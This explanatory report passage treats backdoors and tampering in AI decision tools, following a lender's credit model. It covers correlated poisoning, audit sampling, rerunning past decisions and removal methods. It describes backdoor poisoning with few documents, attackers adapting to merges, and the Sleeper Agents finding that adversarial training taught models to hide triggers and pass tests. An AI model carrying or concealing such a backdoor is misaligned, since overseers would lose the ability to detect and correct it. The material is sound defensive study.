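Correlated errors matter less for tampering than these figures suggest. Suppose only one of the lender's two models has the backdoor. The other would refuse nearly all of the five applications that the first approves, however many ordinary mistakes the two share. Those applications would go to the loan officers, who would refuse them without having to recognise an attack. A high correlation helps because it leaves the officers fewer other disagreements to review.

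The second model is useless only if it has the same backdoor, which shared training data makes possible. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, one likely reason the major models make correlated errors is that they all train on the public internet. Several developers can collect a poisoned web page as easily as an ordinary one. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, so an attacker wouldn't need a separate campaign for each model. If both developers collected those pages and neither filtered them out, both models could learn the same response to the same phrase. They would then agree on all five forced approvals, and their agreement would reassure the lender.

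Two models can also acquire the same backdoor from a shared source. Their suppliers may have fine-tuned the same downloaded base model, or trained on examples labelled by the same contractor, without telling the lender. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two models are independent, and the lender should ask each supplier about its base model and training data.

The safest second model may be a simple scoring formula that the lender fits to its own repayment records, using only income, debts and payment history. The formula doesn't use the loan-purpose field, so a phrase there can't affect its score. If the formula is wrong 8% of the time and its errors are independent of the main model's, the two disagree on about 1,220 applications a month, which is more work for the officers than a more accurate model would create. An attacker who had poisoned the repayment records could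 still influence the formula.

### Second readers and samples of cases

People are a more independent check, because a hidden phrase that manipulates a model doesn't affect a loan officer. The officer should decide before seeing the tool's answer, because someone who sees "approve" first may look for reasons to agree. Even then, people and models will make some of the same errors, because a model trained on officers' past decisions learns their habits. Similarly, a radiologist may miss the same faint tumour as a model trained on radiologists' labels.

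The lender can read a sample of the applications, since reading every one would defeat the purpose of the tool. As with recomputed decisions, a random tenth of the approvals has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five forced ones.

The lender can improve these odds without reading more approvals by making each loan's chance of selection proportional to its size. Suppose the forced approvals are for $50,000 each and the average approved loan is $10,000. If the lender still reads a tenth of all approvals, each forced one has a 50% chance of selection, and the chance of selecting at least one rises to 97%. A thief could respond by asking for smaller loans, but would then steal less. A hospital could similarly send a second radiologist more of the scans on which a missed tumour would do the most harm.

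Sampling protects the lender as a whole better than it protects any one decision. An officer who reads an application can vouch for the model's answer even if the model is compromised. For the approvals that nobody reads, the lender has only an estimate of how many are wrong.

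## What happens to past decisions and to the model once tampering is found

Suppose a loan officer reading a sample of approvals on 30 June finds one that makes no sense, and the lender traces it to altered weights in its model. The tool has screened 60,000 applications since 1 January. The attacker has forced five approvals a month, about 30 in all. The lender has to decide which of the 60,000 decisions still stand. Loan officers would need 18,000 hours to recheck all 36,000 approvals by hand at half an hour each.

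### Rerunning six months of decisions

The lender should first save a copy of the compromised tool, including the weights in memory, because a restart or repair could destroy the evidence.

The lender then has to date the tampering. If it keeps daily backups of the model file, it can hash each one and find the first that differs from the approved file. Suppose that is the backup from 12 January. The file then changed between the 11 January backup and that one, but the intruder may have altered a setting or the weights in memory earlier. The review should therefore start from the last date for which the lender has good evidence that the whole tool was intact, which here is 1 January, when it installed everything afresh.

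Next, the lender recovers the logged applications as customers submitted them, along with the settings in force on each day, and runs them through its reference copy. It also runs them through the saved copy of the compromised tool, which helps to explain any differences. For an application that the tool approved, the possible results are:

| Compromised copy | Reference copy | Likely explanation |
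|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | The tampering didn't affect this decision |
| Approves | Refuses | The tampering changed this decision |
| Refuses | Refuses | Something else changed it, such as a temporary edit in memory, or someone altered the log |
| Refuses | Approves | The tool made this decision before the tampering, or the attacker changed the tool again later |

If one decision in 1,000 is so close to the threshold that rounding can reverse it, the reference copy's decisions will differ from the log on about 90 applications, 30 because of the backdoor and 60 because of rounding. Officers can read all 90 in about 45 hours. The lender can check the rounding estimate by rerunning decisions from before 1 January, which should include no forced approvals.

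The roughly 59,900 decisions on which the log and the reference copy agree can stand because the approved tool would have made them too. About 3,000 of them are still wrong, since the intact tool gets 5% of applications wrong. The lender accepted that error rate when it approved the tool, so the attack is no new reason to reopen those cases.

### When the logs are incomplete

Suppose the lender has lost the applications for two of the six months. Those months contain 20,000 decisions, including 12,000 approvals and about ten forced ones. If the lender can recover the applications from customers or another department, it can rerun them as before. Otherwise, it may have only the resulting loan files to work from.

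Officers could read 600 of the 12,000 approvals in 300 hours. That sample has only a 40% chance of including a forced approval. If it includes none, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the approvals were forced, but that could still mean up to 60. The lender can use the sample to estimate the most it is likely to have lost, but not to determine whether any particular unread approval was forced.

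The logs may also have been altered. An intruder who could change the weights may have been able to delete the five applications from each month's log, and rerunning the remaining ones would then reveal nothing wrong. The lender can guard against this by copying each entry, as the tool makes the decision, to a system that the tool's administrators can't edit. It can also compare the log with the payments it made, since a loan with no logged application needs an explanation.

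### When the reference copy has the same backdoor

If the attacker poisoned the training data, the reference copy will approve the same 30 applications, and the rerun will show no disagreements except those from rounding. The review also has to go back to the day the model entered service, because the model was already compromised then.

The lender could train a new model on data it trusts and compare the model's decisions with those in the log. If they disagree on 3% of applications, as in the earlier example of an authorised update, there will be about 1,800 ordinary disagreements, including about 900 approvals that the new model would refuse. Officers would need about 465 hours to read those 900 approvals and the 30 forced ones.

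The lender can also change the applications instead of the model, which takes less work. It replaces the loan-purpose text in every approved application with a neutral phrase, such as "home improvement", and runs the compromised tool again. Any approval that depended on the attacker's phrase will become a refusal. Some legitimate approvals will also change, because a loan's purpose can properly affect the decision, but the lender can look for a phrase that appears in the original text of several applications whose result changed. The method works only if the whole trigger is in the loan-purpose field.

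### When people have already acted

A rerun shows what the tool should have output in January, but that may not be enough to decide what the lender should do by July. If each forced approval was for $50,000, the lender has paid out $1.5 million. How much it can recover depends on the contracts, what the borrowers knew and whether they still have the money.

Wrongful refusals are harder to put right. The attack that made the model refuse 20 qualified applicants a month in one district would have affected 120 people in six months. The lender can offer them loans now, but some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house they wanted to buy. A hospital whose model was tampered with should first review the cases of patients who would be harmed most by a delay, before it has finished working out when the attack took place.

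Many tools only advise a person who makes the final decision. The reference copy can show that the advice would have been different, but not whether that person would have followed it. Someone who hasn't seen the original advice should decide those cases again.

Past outputs may also have become training data. If the lender trains its next model on applications labelled with last year's decisions, the new model could learn from the 30 forced approvals to approve applications containing the attacker's phrase. The lender needs to correct or remove those records before retraining any model.

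### Restoring or repairing the model

If the attacker edited the weights after approval, the lender can reinstall the reference copy once it has closed the route the attacker used. The model needs repair only if no clean copy exists.

The most dependable repair is to retrain the model from scratch on clean data, which is cheap for a small scoring model and extremely expensive for a large language model. Retraining also depends on finding the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and someone who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss that many.

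Cheaper methods start from the compromised model:

- Fine-tuning continues training on a small clean dataset, in the hope that the model will forget the backdoor.
- Pruning removes units that seem to serve the backdoor, for example those that stay quiet on clean inputs.
- Distillation trains a second model to imitate a first one on clean inputs, so that it copies the useful behaviour without encountering the trigger.

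Fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove a backdoor. Training corrects the weights that contributed to a mistake, and a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on clean examples, so the weights that serve the backdoor may hardly change. This is probably why the backdoor in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network survived retraining on Swedish signs.

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) reports the best-known failure of this kind. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations built the year-triggered coding models that Anthropic later tested with its yes-or-no probe. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical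 Neuron Isolation Pruning* notes that they were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests while the backdoor still worked.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors and tried to make them last, so other backdoors may not survive safety training. Still, their result shows that a lender can't assume later safety training has made a model clean.

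### Removal in the US programme

The TrojAI programme, which ran the blind tests of detectors, later added tests of removal. A repair that stops a backdoor by ruining the model is useless, so the organisers scored each one by its fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. For a clean model, which has no attack to stop, only the accuracy ratio counts. Reese and colleagues report these results for traffic-sign classifiers:

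| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The figure for the last method also appears as 0.97 in one place, but the other figures in the row fit 0.94. Pruning did the most damage to models without a backdoor, which should discourage a lender from pruning as a precaution.

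The method that corrects activations adds a separate network and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so the backdoor would start working again if anyone removed that network. The network compares the activations for each input with those for 300 reference images, then adjusts the input's activations before the model gives its answer. It was trained on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, and a lender would have to build a similar collection of lending models to use the method.

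Another method from the programme, selective amnesia, does change the weights. It first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels, which makes the model forget both its real task and the backdoor. It then reteaches the real task on a few correctly labelled examples. This avoids the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, because the random labels force large changes even where the model was making no mistakes. Reese and colleagues call the method promising but conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal of a backdoor.

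### Diluting a backdoor and pruning its neurons

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, try to dilute a backdoor by mixing the suspect model with a clean one. The user trains the clean model from the original public model, using about 10% of the training data. The simplest way to merge the two is to average each pair of weights:

merged weight = t · clean weight + (1 − t) · suspect weight

where t sets the clean model's share. Chen and colleagues mostly use a variant that follows a curve between the two sets of weights. They also add dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

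One test used an attack in which several trigger words must appear together. In a model that judges film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 100%, while the new method cut it to 3.6%. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 90.0%. Most of the reduction in attacks came from merging, since the definitions alone left the success rate at 91.8%. The method was less successful in one model against a backdoor spread over several turns of a conversation, and 16% of those attacks still worked. An attacker who prepared for the merge by subtracting a clean model's weights in advance kept success rates of 9% to 15%.

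The method relies on the public model being clean. If its developer trained it on poisoned web pages, both models in the mixture will contain the backdoor.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a more targeted change. The method first searches for a short string that makes the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. This string is usually gibberish and looks nothing like the planted trigger, but it works almost as well. The method then compares the model's activations with and without the string, finds the neurons whose activations change most, and shrinks their weights almost to zero. This affects about 0.1% of the neurons and preserves about 97% of the model's normal performance.

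| Model | Attack success before | After ordinary safety fine-tuning | After targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 2.9% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoors in three models but left them working more than half the time in the other two, so success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. After pruning, the backdoor in Llama-2 still worked 9.4% of the time, which would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

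All these backdoors removed a model's safeguards, and whoever runs the search needs to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for. The lender knows its attacker wants approvals, so it could search for strings that get hopeless applications approved.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

To remove a backdoor by editing neurons, a defender must find the neurons that cause the backdoor behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a defender could pick the wrong ones. The study used language models with a harmless backdoor, in which three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French or German.

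They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations x into a sum of many directions dⱼ, only a few of which are active at a time:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Here b is a fixed offset and hⱼ measures how strongly feature j is active. To see whether a feature controls the behaviour, the researchers set its hⱼ to zero on triggered prompts and checked whether the model stopped switching language. They also added its direction on ordinary prompts and checked whether the model started switching.

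In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention component responded to every prompt with the French trigger and to none of the comparison text, but removing the selected features from that component had no effect on the switch to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, did affect it. Removing a selected group of them cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. For German, a similar removal cut the share from 92% to zero, although adding the features to ordinary prompts hardly ever produced German.

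These figures come from autoencoders trained on text that included many examples of the trigger. When the training text contained no examples, 39% of triggered prompts still switched to each language after the best valid removals. Even then, the researchers used the trigger to choose which features to remove, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger should expect worse results. Any such repair creates a new model, so the lender has to test its behaviour directly by running the 30 applications again and repeating the approval tests.

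### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess people's creditworthiness. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, which concerns validity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, which concerns integrity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify a test that a model must pass, and proving that a model has no backdoor would hardly be feasible with current detection and removal methods.

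Under Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, and its provider and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep theirs under the rules for financial records. The Act doesn't require a credit tool's log to contain every application in full, so a lender could comply and still be unable to rerun its decisions. A lender that deleted logs after six months would also have no record of the start of any attack that had run longer than that.

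The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker gives deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the incident. The definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discriminatory refusals in one district might therefore count more readily than 30 fraudulent loans, while a backdoor that nobody has used might not count at all. Providers also must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the cause before they tell the authorities, which is another reason to save the compromised copy before repairing it.

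None of these duties binds the lender yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, changed the timetable, citing delays in preparing technical standards. The amended *Article 113* postpones the sections that contain the accuracy, security and logging rules. The start date for credit assessment, among other uses, moved to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for incident reporting.

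### American guidance and evidence in court

In the United States, NIST's current guide to attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), is voluntary. It classifies attacks, including poisoning and backdoors, and describes defences such as filtering training data and reconstructing triggers, and their limits. It uses "integrity violation" for an attack that makes a model's outputs wrong, so the term partly overlaps with the EU's accuracy rule. The Microsoft package that stole credentials would fail a signature check, but it wouldn't be an integrity violation in this sense if the tool's answers stayed correct. The guide doesn't set an accuracy level for any particular tool or specify which past decisions the tool's owner should reopen.

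A compromised tool's past outputs may also end up in court. Under US federal rules, an expert witness has to show that an opinion rests on reliable methods, but a party might offer a machine's output without any expert. The version of proposed Rule 707 published for comment in August 2025, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would hold output offered this way to the same standard as expert testimony. Stone writes in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* that the party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts.

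The rule's future is uncertain. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, and that the committee decided in May 2026 to gather more views and hold a small conference that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

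The proposed rule is mainly about validity. It doesn't expressly require proof that nobody had altered the system, although an opponent could argue that a method isn't reliable if someone has tampered with it. Existing rules already let a party use a matching hash to authenticate a copy of a file, but a match shows only that the copy is faithful to the original. Evidence of general accuracy wouldn't settle a dispute over a single loan, because even the compromised tool was right on 94.95% of applications. The lender would do better to show the court the logged application and what the reference copy decided when given the same facts.
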